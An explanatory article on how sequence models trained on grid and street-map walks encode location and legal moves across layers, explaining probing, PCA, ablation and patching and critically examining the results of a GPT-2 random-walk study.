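# How sequence models trained on navigation encode location and action across their layers

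## Navigation as a sequence task, and how a model's layers are read

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered list of symbols and predicts the next one. Language models, the best-known kind, work on text, but the symbols can also record a walk as a list of places and the moves between them. Several research groups have trained sequence models on walks through grids, mazes and street maps and then examined the numbers inside the models. Because the researchers know these small worlds completely, they can compare what each layer holds with the true map.

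In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", in which each pair of letters names a place on a 4×4 grid. The text gives no coordinates and does not mark the edges of the grid. The model trained on random walks still develops a code for location. In the last layers, before the model predicts the next move, this code gives way to a grouping of places by the moves they allow. How far such a finding can be trusted depends on how researchers read a layer.

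### A walk as a string of tokens

A token is the unit that a model takes in and predicts. In this format every place name is a token and so is every direction. Take a short walk on a 4×4 grid, with columns x numbered 0 to 3 from the west and rows y numbered 0 to 3 from the south: "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH". If ab lies at (1, 3), the four places are these:

| Place | Sequence position | Location (x, y) | Legal moves |
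|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1, and again 9 | (1, 3) | EAST, SOUTH, WEST |
| cd | 3 | (2, 3) | EAST, SOUTH, WEST |
| ef | 5 | (2, 2) | all four |
| gh | 7 | (1, 2) | all four |

The four moves cancel out, so the ninth token must be ab. During training, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Only one token can correctly follow a direction, but several legal directions can usually follow a place name, so the best the model can do there is spread its probability over them, and this spread is called the next-move distribution.

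Baumgartner and colleagues drew new names for every walk, so their model could not memorise that ab belongs to the northern row and had to infer the layout from each walk. The sequence "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef" shows only that ab is not in the easternmost column or the southernmost row. Their training walks ran to 120 steps, about the number a random walker needs on average to visit all 16 places.

The model can make some predictions without representing space. If "gh NORTH ab" had occurred earlier in the walk, the model could find "gh NORTH" and copy what followed. Transformers, the family of networks that includes GPT-2, readily learn this kind of copying, so good next-token accuracy on long walks is by itself weak evidence of an internal map. In the loop above, the pair "gh NORTH" is new, so copying fails and the model has to combine the moves.

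Other experiments leave out the place names. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a walk is only a string of moves, so the model can recover the location only by adding them up. The model in *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) receives the origin and destination of a Manhattan taxi ride, followed by the turns.

In all these formats, location in the world differs from sequence position, which is a token's place in the input order. In the example, ab has one location and two sequence positions. Transformers receive sequence position through a positional encoding in each token's starting vector, but they have to work out location. The two can still be correlated. If a walker always starts from the same place, it can be at most three steps from there after three moves, so a code for sequence position alone would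 carry a little information about location.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, the version Baumgartner and colleagues used) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in this case. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes, for each token, a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to bring in information from elsewhere in the sequence. At NORTH, for example, attention could fetch information from gh and from the earlier moves. The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there:

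new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Here h is the hidden state, the vector for one token at one layer. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that the components read from and write to. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final h into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

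Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. A location code can therefore still be present in a late layer where another signal has become much larger.

The token at which researchers read the stream also matters. The model has to predict a direction from the vector at ef and a place name from the vector at NORTH. An action-related code in the last layers at a place token is therefore close to what the training task requires, and the same layers at a direction token may hold something quite different.

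### What a layer might hold

"Knowing where it is" could mean several things for a model, and the example separates most of them. A code for coordinates would put ab and cd close together, since they are neighbours. A code for the identity of the place would only distinguish the 16 places, without encoding which are near each other. A code for affordance, the set of legal moves, would represent ab and cd identically, because both lie on the northern edge away from the corners. Affordance is coarser than location because a 4×4 grid has 16 locations but only nine sets of legal moves, one for each corner, one for each side and one for the four central places.

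The next-move distribution is another distinct quantity, but in a plain random walk, where every legal move is equally likely, the affordance determines it completely. At ab, for example, the correct prediction is one third for each of the three legal directions. The best predictions on such data therefore can't show on their own whether a layer represents the legal moves or their probabilities. If the walker has a goal, the two differ, because a legal move can be unlikely. The model may then also represent the direction from the walker to the goal.

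A model may contain several of these codes at once. Beckmann and colleagues found that their Manhattan model represents individual intersections, that these representations favor the moves that are legal there, and that a separate code gives the direction of the destination. So a late layer that carries an action-related code may still carry the location code.

Papers in this area often call a learned location code a cognitive map, a term borrowed from the study of animals. The psychologist Edward Tolman used it in 1948 for what rats learn about a maze beyond a chain of responses, and John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 that the hippocampus, a brain region, stores such maps. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for knowledge of the layout together with knowledge of how actions lead from one state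 to another, which lets an animal locate itself and plan a route. The evidence from brains includes place cells, which fire at particular locations, and grid cells, which fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Under the paper's definition, a set of coordinates in one layer is only part of a cognitive map, because the model must also represent which place a given move leads to.

### Principal component analysis

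Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces vectors with hundreds of numbers to two or three that a person can plot. Applied to a walking model, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on many walks and save the hidden state at each place token, at one chosen layer.
2. Average the vectors that belong to the same place, so that differences between visits largely cancel. Baumgartner and colleagues averaged repeated visits within each walk.
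3. Centre the data by subtracting the overall mean, and stack the n resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix X.
4. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n)XᵀX and find its eigenvectors, the directions u for which Cu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along u, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that direction's share of the total.
5. Project each centred vector x onto the directions with the largest eigenvalues, by computing u·x, and plot the results.

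Researchers use the true coordinates to decide which vectors to average and, afterwards, to colour the points, but the calculation itself does not use them. If the points form a grid, the layout was already in the averaged vectors.

PCA ranks directions by variance, which is not the same as importance to the model. Suppose the average vector for the place (x, y) on a 4×4 grid were 3x along one direction plus 2y along another at right angles to it. Each coordinate runs from 0 to 3 and has a variance of 1.25, so the two eigenvalues would be 9 × 1.25 = 11.25 and 4 × 1.25 = 5. The first axis would carry 69% of the variance and the second 31%, and the plot would show a stretched 4×4 lattice. If a later layer added a third direction, at right angles to both, that carried the number of legal moves with a variance of 18, this direction would become the first axis and x would become the second. A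 two-dimensional plot would then no longer show y, although every vector would still contain it.

### Linear probes and the logit lens

A linear probe starts from a known quantity and asks whether a simple formula can recover it from the hidden state. For coordinates the formula is

ŷ = Wh + b

where h is the hidden state, ŷ is the predicted pair (x, y), W is a matrix with two rows, and b is a pair of constants. Researchers choose W and b to make the squared error as small as possible on a set of examples, and should then test the probe on examples that they held back. The model itself does not change. The usual score is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average location. Perfect prediction gives 1, and a probe no better than the average gives 0. On a 4×4 grid whose places are all equally common in the data, an R² of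 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 of a grid step in each coordinate.

A high R² for coordinates does not by itself show that a layer contains a map. If a layer gave each of the 16 places its own direction, all at right angles, the places would have no spatial arrangement, but a linear probe could still read the coordinates perfectly because W could list the right pair for each place. One check is PCA, which would show no grid in this case. Another is a control task, one of the standards Barez and colleagues recommend for probing, in which researchers give the probe random labels and compare its score with its score on the true ones. Here, they could assign each place a random pair of coordinates. If the probe recovers these as well as the true ones, it is reading place identity rather than layout. A third check is to train the probe on some places and test it on others.

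A low score is ambiguous too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may fail only because the information is encoded in a form that a linear formula cannot recover. More flexible probes can recover such forms, but a flexible enough probe may also compute the answer itself from unrelated cues.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. At ef, one could track how the rankings of the four directions change from layer to layer. The method assumes that the earlier layer already represents information in the format the output matrix can decode, which is often untrue. Finding no clear move in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet selected one.

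### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe shows that information can be decoded from a hidden state, but the model's later layers may not use it. For example, a hidden state at NORTH might contain accurate coordinates left over from earlier processing while the model produced the next place name by copying. The probe would score just as well as if the model had used the coordinates.

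*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this gap in image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of the tokens that covered the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but replacing their activity no longer changed the answer. Someone who used peak probe accuracy to locate the counting would therefore have picked the wrong layers.

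To find out what information a model uses, researchers change its internal activity and observe the output. One method, ablation, removes part of that activity. Baumgartner and colleagues set the hidden states of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to a chosen layer, which tests whether the model still needs the record of past moves from that layer on. A narrower version removes only the direction w that a probe has found, replacing h with h − (h·w / w·w)w. Elazar and colleagues tested language models this way in 2021 and, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, found that a probe's performance does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on the information. If behaviour doesn't change after an ablation, the information may still be in use, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

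Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher might copy the hidden state at EAST in one walk over the hidden state at SOUTH in a second walk. If the model then predicts the place east of the second walker, the copied vector carried the direction of the move. If it predicts the place that came next in the first walk, the vector carried an answer the model had already computed.

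Steering adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction often comes from a probe or from the difference between two average hidden states. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and then steered the model to test whether its output shifted towards a chosen spatial relation. Such a shift is evidence that the direction influences the output, but it does not fully explain the mechanism, because a large α can disturb several things at once.

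Interventions are most informative when they distinguish the roles of two candidate codes. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the code for the destination's direction from their Manhattan model, the model still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. A probe could have found both kinds of information, but the ablation was needed to show that making legal moves did not depend on the code for the destination's direction.

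## A GPT-2 model trained on random walks: from location to available moves

Baumgartner and colleagues trained three models on walks written as text and examined each one layer by layer. The Foraging Model learned to continue random walks. The other two, SP-Hamiltonian and SP-Random Walk, learned to read a walk and then write a shortest path (SP) between two of its places. Only the Foraging Model arranged the places in a clean grid in its middle layers and then regrouped them by their legal moves. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude from this contrast that exploratory data leads a model to build a map, while goal-directed data leads it to narrower shortcuts.

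### The three models

All three models have the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters. Baumgartner and colleagues generated one million of the 120-step walks described earlier to train the Foraging Model and another 10,000 to test it.

SP-Hamiltonian received a Hamiltonian walk, one that visits all 16 places exactly once, followed by a start and a goal. Such a walk shows the model every place but only 15 of the grid's 24 connections, so the model has to infer the others and can't find most paths by copying a stretch of its input. SP-Random Walk is the same model after further training on random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of Hamiltonian ones. Random walks of that length often miss part of the grid, so Baumgartner and colleagues kept only tasks in which the walk visited every place that a valid shortest path might need.

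Both shortest-path models were also trained with a masked loss, so only errors on the path changed the weights. A shortest path on a 4×4 grid has about four places on average, while the walk has 16 or more, so without the mask most of the training signal would have come from the walk.

| | Foraging Model | SP-Hamiltonian | SP-Random Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the input | random, 120 steps | visits all 16 places once | random, 10–50 steps |
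| Task | continue the walk | write a shortest path | write a shortest path |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | the whole walk | the path only | the path only |
| Passes through the training data | 2 | 12 | 20 more |
| Batch size | 16 | 256 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Baumgartner and colleagues released the paper on 17 November 2025 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop. They do not appear to have published a revised version, so several small mistakes in the text remain, and some affect how to interpret the results.

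### From location to legal moves, layer by layer

In layers 1 to 3 of the Foraging Model, the vectors at place tokens hold only weak, noisy information about location. A linear probe for the coordinates has an R² of 0.15 at layer 1. On a 4×4 grid, this amounts to a typical error of 1.03 grid steps per coordinate, compared with 1.12 from always guessing the centre. R² then rises steadily, levels off around layer 7 and peaks at about 0.93 at layer 8. PCA also shows the places forming a grid by layer 7, with the first two components running along its x and y axes.

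A probe given only the legal moves at each place would score close to the peak, so the peak score is less impressive than it looks. The probes were also trained on only 500 examples per layer. A plain least-squares probe with 768 weights per coordinate can usually fit that many examples perfectly, whatever they contain. The score at layer 1 is low, so Baumgartner and colleagues probably either scored the probe on held-out examples or regularized it, but they do not report which.

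They also call the location code Cartesian, meaning that x and y have separate directions at right angles. Their evidence is a cosine of −0.0415 between the probe's weight vectors for x and y, where 0 would be an exact right angle. The appendix identifies the vectors this way, but the main text attributes the number to the principal components, which are at right angles by construction. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude, so unrelated directions would give a similar result. The cosine rules out x and y largely sharing a direction, but it is weak evidence for anything more.

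The grid layout disappears in layers 11 and 12. A three-component PCA of layer 12, run on 1,000 walks of 120 steps, shows the four corners as four separate clusters. The other eight places along the edge group by the moves they share, and the four central places merge into one cluster. In the earlier example, ab would now lie with cd, and ef with gh. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* describes a similar late change and links it to the prediction the output layer has to produce.

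Baumgartner and colleagues write that these clusters replace the coordinates. PCA can't establish that, since a smaller component might still separate the places within a cluster. The probe scores plateau from about layer 7 on, which suggests that the coordinates stay readable while the clusters form, but a pure affordance code would produce nearly the same plateau. The four central places have identical legal moves, so testing whether a probe can tell them apart at layer 12 would settle the question, but Baumgartner and colleagues do not report such a test. The regrouping does change what dominates the hidden states, but the model may or may not lose location information in the process.

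The PCA plots also use different grid sizes, which complicates their interpretation. The plots comparing the Foraging Model with SP-Random Walk come from 50-step walks on 3×3 grids, although both models were trained on 4×4 grids. The layer 12 clusters come from 4×4 grids. On a 3×3 grid, each of the nine places has its own set of legal moves, so those plots cannot distinguish a location code from an affordance code.

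A related model gives some independent support for the location code in the middle layers. Spens and Burgess (2026), who also worked on the Foraging study, used the same text format in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* to simulate how the brain might draw general knowledge from replayed memories. They trained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, on 20 random walks from each of 100,000 relabelled 3×3 grids. The trained model could infer places on grids as large as 6×6. At layer 12, places closer together on the grid had closer vectors, and PCA over walks from many different grids gave one shared layout. A GPT-2 medium trained only on ordinary language showed neither pattern.

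Spens and Burgess repeated the training with walks through family trees, such as "lk PARENT_OF nd SIBLING_OF re", and that model's hidden states separated the three generations. These models thus seem to learn the structure of a graph, and a map of space is one kind of graph. Spens and Burgess ran their PCA on the middle layer and on 3×3 grids, so they did not test whether hidden states regroup by legal moves in the late layers.

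### When the model no longer needs the earlier moves

Baumgartner and colleagues tested at what depth the model stops needing the moves it has read. While the model completed loops, they zeroed all direction tokens but the last, at one layer after another. A loop is a walk around a square or rectangle, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", after which the model has to name aa. The layers below the zeroed one had processed the moves normally. From the zeroed layer upwards, the model could use only what those lower layers had already copied to other tokens.

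For loops of 4 to 12 hops, accuracy is near zero when the moves are ablated in the early layers. It recovers when the ablation comes later, over layers 6 to 8, and is 100% when it comes at layer 8 or later. Failure is expected in the lowest layers because the ablation deletes the moves before any layer has read them. But it does show that the model isn't simply returning the first name in the walk, which is always the correct answer, because that would not require the moves.

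Two-hop loops, such as "aa NORTH bb SOUTH", recover much sooner, reaching 65% at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend from the last direction to the second-to-last place, which is where a reversed move leads. Some of the 65% may come from guessing, since a two-hop loop contains only one other place to name.

The strongest evidence for the location code is that the PCA grid, the peak of the probe and the recovery from ablation all fall at layer 7 or 8, although they rest on different data and calculations. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that by layer 8 the model has turned the record of moves into a self-sufficient coordinate system.

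The ablation alone doesn't show this. The last direction token also passes through the lower layers, where it can attend to all the earlier moves. By layer 8 it might already hold the answer, the name aa, and then zeroing the earlier moves would do no harm even if the place tokens carried no coordinates. The paper doesn't test whether changing the location code at a place token makes the model name a different place, which would be one way to separate these possibilities.

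Closing a loop also doesn't require a full map. The model only has to track its net displacement from the start, because a loop closes when the eastward and northward sums are both zero, wherever it lies on the grid. The model does have to know where the edges are to group places by legal moves, as the late layers do. None of the interventions tests those late clusters, but they very probably affect the prediction, because they are prominent in the last layer and the output matrix is applied directly to that layer.

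### What layer 1 passes on

Baumgartner and colleagues used activation patching to study a single step. They copied activity at the last direction token in layer 1 from a donor walk ending in, for example, "gh EAST" to a recipient walk from another context ending in "kl NORTH". In 97.4% of trials, the model then predicted the place east of kl. In 2.2% it predicted the place east of gh, the donor's own answer, and in 0.4% it predicted something else. The copied activity almost always worked as an instruction to go east, regardless of the starting place.

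The paper infers that layer 1 performs the core spatial computation. Whether the result supports this depends on what the experiment copied, and the paper gives two accounts of that. The formula in the appendix describes copying the complete hidden state. That vector still includes the embedding of the word EAST, so copying it comes close to editing the prompt, and the model might well have followed the new direction even if layer 1 had added nothing.

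The figure caption describes copying only the attention output. If so, the word NORTH remains in the recipient's residual stream but the model still goes east, which would mean that the later layers get the direction mainly from the attention output at layer 1. The text also reports that patching the attention output had an effect only at layer 1, which fits the caption better than the formula.

The number of trials is also inconsistent, with 100 in the text and 1,000 in the caption. A share of 97.4% is impossible with 100 trials, so 1,000 is presumably correct. A smaller experiment, with 100 trials for each head, suggests that several heads transfer the direction. Six of the 12 heads in layer 1 could each transfer it at least 60% of the time as the only active head in that layer.

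On either account, the activity at layer 1 carries information about which way to go but very little about where the walker is. The model must combine the two later. How layers 2 to 7 do this is unknown, and Baumgartner and colleagues describe these layers as largely a black box.

### Short walks and long walks

The Foraging Model's accuracy in predicting the next step depends on how much of the walk it has read. It was right 100% of the time after 2 or 3 steps, 71% after about 11, and more than 96% beyond 30. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret the dip as a change of strategy. They argue that on short walks the model tends to reverse its last move, which is always legal and leads to a place whose name it has seen, and that on long walks it uses its map. On their account, at around 11 steps the model has stopped using the simple rule but its map is still incomplete.

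Their evidence for the simple rule is a measure they call reverse bias:

B = z(reverse) − average of z over the other legal moves

Here z is the model's logit for a direction. B, computed on 500 random walks at each length, is 0.114 after 2 or 3 steps, 0.029 around 11 steps and close to zero on long walks. A logit difference of 0.114 makes the reversal about 12% more probable than a typical alternative.

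A bias of that size doesn't require a separate rule. Suppose the walker has moved once, to the east, and is equally likely to be at any of the 12 places that move can reach. Going back west is legal at all 12, north and south are each legal at nine, and continuing east is legal at eight. The best possible predictor spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves at each place and averages over the 12 places. It gives west 33%, north and south 24% each, and east 19%, which is a reverse bias of about 0.4, more than three times that of the Foraging Model. As a longer walk reveals where the edges are, this predictor's bias shrinks towards zero. A model that estimated the legal moves from the evidence so far, and never switched strategy, would show the same decline.

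The loop experiments also fit poorly with a switch between mechanisms. Loops of 4 to 12 hops are well below the 30 steps at which accuracy recovers, yet the model solves them through layers 6 to 8, and reversing the last move could not solve them. The two mechanisms therefore seem to be available at the same walk length. Baumgartner and colleagues also report that the model names the next place without error when given the direction, but drops to 98.3% when it has to choose the direction as well. (The perfect score must leave out first visits or accept any unused name, because no model can predict a newly drawn name.) The dip around 11 steps therefore probably has more to do with uncertainty about the edges than with losing track of location.

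Even so, 71% is oddly low. A random walker on a 4×4 grid has an average of 3.17 legal moves out of four, so a direction picked at random would be legal about 79% of the time. A model that always reversed its last step would never make an illegal move. The model is trained to predict accurate probabilities, not to choose safe moves, but this alone would not push its score below random guessing. The scoring of names may again be a cause, since many neighbouring places are still unvisited after 11 steps.

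In the appendix, Baumgartner and colleagues describe the early bias as a rule like "don't go backwards", which is the opposite of what a positive B means. They also connect the bias's decline with the coordinates that settle at layer 8. But the bias changes with the length of the walk, while the coordinates change with depth in the network. Connecting the two would require separate probes for short and long walks.

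Two tests went beyond ordinary walks on the model's own grid. After a walk through all 16 places, the model named the starting place every time when the next move led back there, which requires combining the whole sequence of moves. On 5×5 grids, larger than any in its training, its next-step accuracy was 98.3%. The same figure appears for the choice of direction and place together, so one of the two may be a copying error. The 5×5 result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a direction chosen at random is legal about 84% of the time on a grid of that size, and a model that mistook the fourth column for the edge would avoid some legal moves without lowering its score.

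### The shortest-path models

SP-Hamiltonian wrote a correct shortest path in 100% of cases on its own task, where it is given a Hamiltonian walk. Its hidden states nevertheless show no clean grid. In every layer, PCA puts each place almost on top of its mirror image across the grid's horizontal midline. Baumgartner and colleagues regard this as a brittle form of compression that exploits the symmetry of Hamiltonian walks.

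The mirrored plots can't show everything the model encodes about location, though. A goal in the top row is north of a place in the bottom row but level with that place's mirror image, so the two places need different paths. A model that writes both paths correctly must distinguish the places somewhere, either in a smaller component or at later tokens, while it writes the path. The caption also mistakenly gives (0, 0) and (0, 2) as mirror images on a 4×4 grid. They would be mirror images on a 3×3 grid, but with four rows, the mirror image of row 0 is row 3.

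Like the Foraging Model, SP-Random Walk has a noisy grid in its early layers. The noise persists through the middle layers, and by layer 12 the points have collapsed into narrow columns that Baumgartner and colleagues could not interpret.

Ablating direction tokens affects the two shortest-path models differently than the Foraging Model. As Baumgartner and colleagues ablated the tokens at progressively later layers, both models recovered gradually but continued to depend on the tokens through all 12 layers. They conclude that these models compute location by continually adding up moves, without ever forming a stable map.

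However, the two ablation experiments are not quite comparable. The Foraging Model produced a single name at the end of a loop, whereas the shortest-path models wrote a whole path and could use the walk again at every step. An average over paths of many lengths could also rise gradually even if each length had its own sharp threshold.

Both models transferred poorly to 5×5 grids. SP-Hamiltonian found 83% of paths between neighbouring places but none between places seven or more moves apart. It scored 3.6% on paths straight across the grid, which take four moves in one direction, one more than the training grids allowed. It scored 0% with walks of any length other than the one it had trained on. SP-Random Walk did better, averaging 42.2% on 5×5 grids and 17.38% on 6×6 grids. It found 78% of the paths straight across a 5×5 grid, but only 28.6% of paths longer than six moves, the greatest distance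 possible on a 4×4 grid.

The Foraging Model's 98.3% is a score for single steps, so it can't be compared directly with these numbers, which count a path as correct only if every step is right. At 98.3% per step, a model would complete about 87% of eight-step paths even if it planned perfectly otherwise. Baumgartner and colleagues did not test whether the Foraging Model can plan a path to a goal.

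### Whether exploration produces the map

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the difference between the internal representations of the Foraging Model and SP-Hamiltonian mainly to the different kinds of walk they were trained on. The models also differ in their required outputs, the tokens that counted towards the loss, the length of their walks and the amount of training, any of which could have contributed.

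The loss mask may well matter most. In a Foraging walk, the model is trained to predict the next move at every place token, which directly rewards a vector there that reflects location and edges. In the shortest-path models, the loss excludes predictions at the walk's place tokens, so training improves their vectors only to the extent that later predictions of the path depend on them. The mask could therefore explain a missing map at those tokens, regardless of the kind of walk in the input.

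The models also received different amounts of feedback. A 120-step walk contains about 240 tokens to predict, while an average shortest path contains about seven. The Foraging Model learned from nearly six times as many predictions in its two passes as SP-Hamiltonian did in 12 passes.

SP-Random Walk comes closest to a controlled comparison because it also received random walks as input. Its representations became more grid-like and its transfer improved, but it depended on the direction tokens as much as before. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the further training changed the representations but not the algorithm. But the result could equally mean that a model has to predict random walks step by step, not just receive them as input. The further training also used a tenth of the earlier learning rate, which would make a change of algorithm less likely.

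A few more training runs could separate these explanations. If SP-Hamiltonian formed a grid when trained without the loss mask, the mask would be responsible for the missing grid. A model that learned the shortest-path task from random walks alone, without starting from SP-Hamiltonian's weights, would show how much of the old algorithm was left over. If a model trained to predict every token of Hamiltonian walks still formed no grid, this would support the original claim about exploratory data. The limits that Baumgartner and colleagues name include the small grid, the small model and the lack of a mechanistic explanation for the shortest-path models' failures.

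Evidence from a street map favours their claim. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi models with the same architecture and next-token objective, one trained on noisy shortest paths and the other on random walks. They could reliably decode 17.1% of intersections from the shortest-path model and 99.6% from the random-walk model, although the amount of training differed there too.

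## What a grid-shaped PCA plot can and cannot show

On a small grid, a layer that represents only the legal moves at each place (a pure affordance code) can produce a PCA plot that looks like a map, and a probe can read the coordinates from that layer with high accuracy. Baumgartner and colleagues relied on both kinds of evidence for the location code in the middle layers of their Foraging Model. They did not do the short calculation of how a pure affordance code would have scored on the same tests.

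### A map drawn from legal moves

Four numbers, (N, S, E, W), can describe the moves available at each place, with 1 for a legal move and 0 for a blocked one. On an n×n grid, W is 0 only in the westernmost column and E is 0 only in the easternmost. W − E is therefore −1 in the west column, +1 in the east column and 0 everywhere in between.

A 3×3 grid has only one column in between, so the coordinates follow exactly from the legal moves:

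x = 1 + W − E and y = 1 + S − N

All nine places have different codes, and a linear probe predicts their coordinates from these codes with an R² of 1. On a grid of this size, neither a probe nor a PCA plot can separate location from affordance.

PCA on the four numbers is also easy to do by hand. If all places count equally, each number has a variance of (n − 1)/n², E and W have a covariance of −1/n², and so do N and S. The two pairs are uncorrelated with each other. The principal components are then the differences and sums within each pair:

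| Components | Eigenvalue | 3×3 grid | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (E − W)/√2 and (N − S)/√2 | 1/n | 1/3 each | 1/4 each |
| (E + W)/√2 and (N + S)/√2 | (n − 2)/n² | 1/9 each | 1/8 each |

On a 3×3 grid, the first two principal components account for 75% of the variance and place the nine points in an evenly spaced square. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, PCA may return the square at any angle. On a 4×4 grid, the first two components account for 67% of the variance, and the 16 places fall on only nine points, again in a 3×3 square. Each corner has its own point, the two middle places on each side share one, and the four central places share the point in the centre.

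The published plots show layer 7 on 3×3 grids and the clusters at layer 12 on 4×4 grids. If both layers used the same code for legal moves, the first plot would show a nine-point map and the second would show nine clusters. So the two plots alone can't show that the code changed from location to legal moves between those layers.

The Foraging Model was trained only on 4×4 grids, so on a 3×3 grid it might predict moves as if there were a fourth column and get some legal moves wrong. This would not remove the ambiguity. If the model treated the missing column as equally likely to be on the east or the west, W − E would average −½, 0 and +½ in the three columns from west to east, which is still linear in x.

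### How well legal moves predict coordinates

On larger grids the affordance code loses information, and the loss has a simple formula. The best linear probe for x is

x̂ = (n − 1)/2 × (1 + W − E)

This probe is exactly right in the two outer columns and guesses the middle of the grid everywhere else, so all its error comes from the n − 2 inner columns. Their x values have a variance of (n − 1)(n − 3)/12, and they hold a share (n − 2)/n of the places. Over the whole grid, x has a variance of (n² − 1)/12. Dividing the error by this total gives

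1 − R² = (n − 2)(n − 3)/(n(n + 1))

R² = 6(n − 1)/(n(n + 1))

The score is slightly lower if the examples come from random walks. In the long run, a random walker visits each place in proportion to its number of legal moves, so the inner columns get more weight.

| Grid | R², places weighted equally | R², weighted by visits | Typical error in steps, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
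| 4×4 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 5×5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 10×10 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| 20×20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 4.9 |

The affordance code also makes the probe axes perpendicular. The weights on (N, S, E, W) are proportional to (0, 0, −1, 1) for x and (−1, 1, 0, 0) for y, so the cosine between them is exactly 0. In a real hidden state, this would hold exactly only if the four numbers were encoded along perpendicular directions of equal length, but roughly perpendicular directions would give a cosine close to 0. A cosine near 0 is therefore not evidence that the model encodes Cartesian coordinates rather than legal moves.

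The Foraging Model's peak score of 0.93 is still higher than both 0.90 and 0.87. Even with only 100 test examples, the score of a pure affordance code would vary by little more than 0.01 from sample to sample. If Baumgartner and colleagues scored their probe on held-out examples, layer 8 probably does represent something beyond the legal moves. But the margin is small, since legal moves alone leave 10% to 13% of the variance unexplained on a 4×4 grid and the probe at layer 8 left 7%.

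Ablating the direction tokens gives better evidence. When the ablation starts at layer 8, the model still outputs the right place at the end of a loop. It could not do this from the legal moves alone, because the four central places all allow the same four moves but have different neighbours. So the model must represent more about the walker's location than which moves are legal. Whether it uses the grid in the PCA plot to do this is still unknown.

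### Why similar neighbours produce a map

A second kind of code also produces a map-like PCA plot. If a layer gives nearby places similar vectors and distant places dissimilar ones, the principal components will look like coordinates even if the layer has no separate directions for x and y.

The reason lies in a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L, which has each place's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for every pair of neighbours. For a row of n places, the University of Vienna's *Discrete Cosine Transformation* gives its eigenvectors as cos(kπ(x + ½)/n), with eigenvalues 2(1 − cos(kπ/n)). For a square grid, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show, each eigenvector is a row pattern multiplied by a column pattern, and the eigenvalues add. Apart from the constant pattern, which centring removes, the two smoothest patterns on the grid are therefore

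cos(π(x + ½)/n) and cos(π(y + ½)/n)

If the similarity between places is a decreasing function of L, these are exactly the first two principal components. If similarity depends on distance in some other smooth way, they usually approximate those components well, with some distortion from the edges of the grid.

On a 4×4 grid, the first cosine is 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92 across the four columns. The plot is therefore a map of the grid with the outer columns slightly closer to their neighbours. Unlike the affordance code, it separates the central places. A probe that used only the plot's two components would predict location with an R² of 0.995, or about 0.985 on a very large grid.

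A PCA plot can show a grid even when the vectors for neighbouring places are only slightly similar. For example, 16 places in a four-by-four grid could start with vectors at right angles to each other, which contain no spatial arrangement. If each place then exchanges a tenth of its vector with each neighbour, a central place keeps 60% of its own vector and a corner keeps 80%. The first two components now show the grid, although they carry only 24% of the variance. A network could mix vectors this way without adding up moves, for example through attention heads that copy earlier tokens.

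Population geneticists met this problem before neural network researchers did. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies across continents and read the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that such patterns appear whenever genetic similarity falls with distance. In ten simulations with constant, uniform migration across a square habitat, the first component always showed a gradient and the second a perpendicular gradient, typically followed by a saddle and a mound, even though no particular migration had produced these shapes. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) later introduced a version of PCA that corrects for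 the effect.

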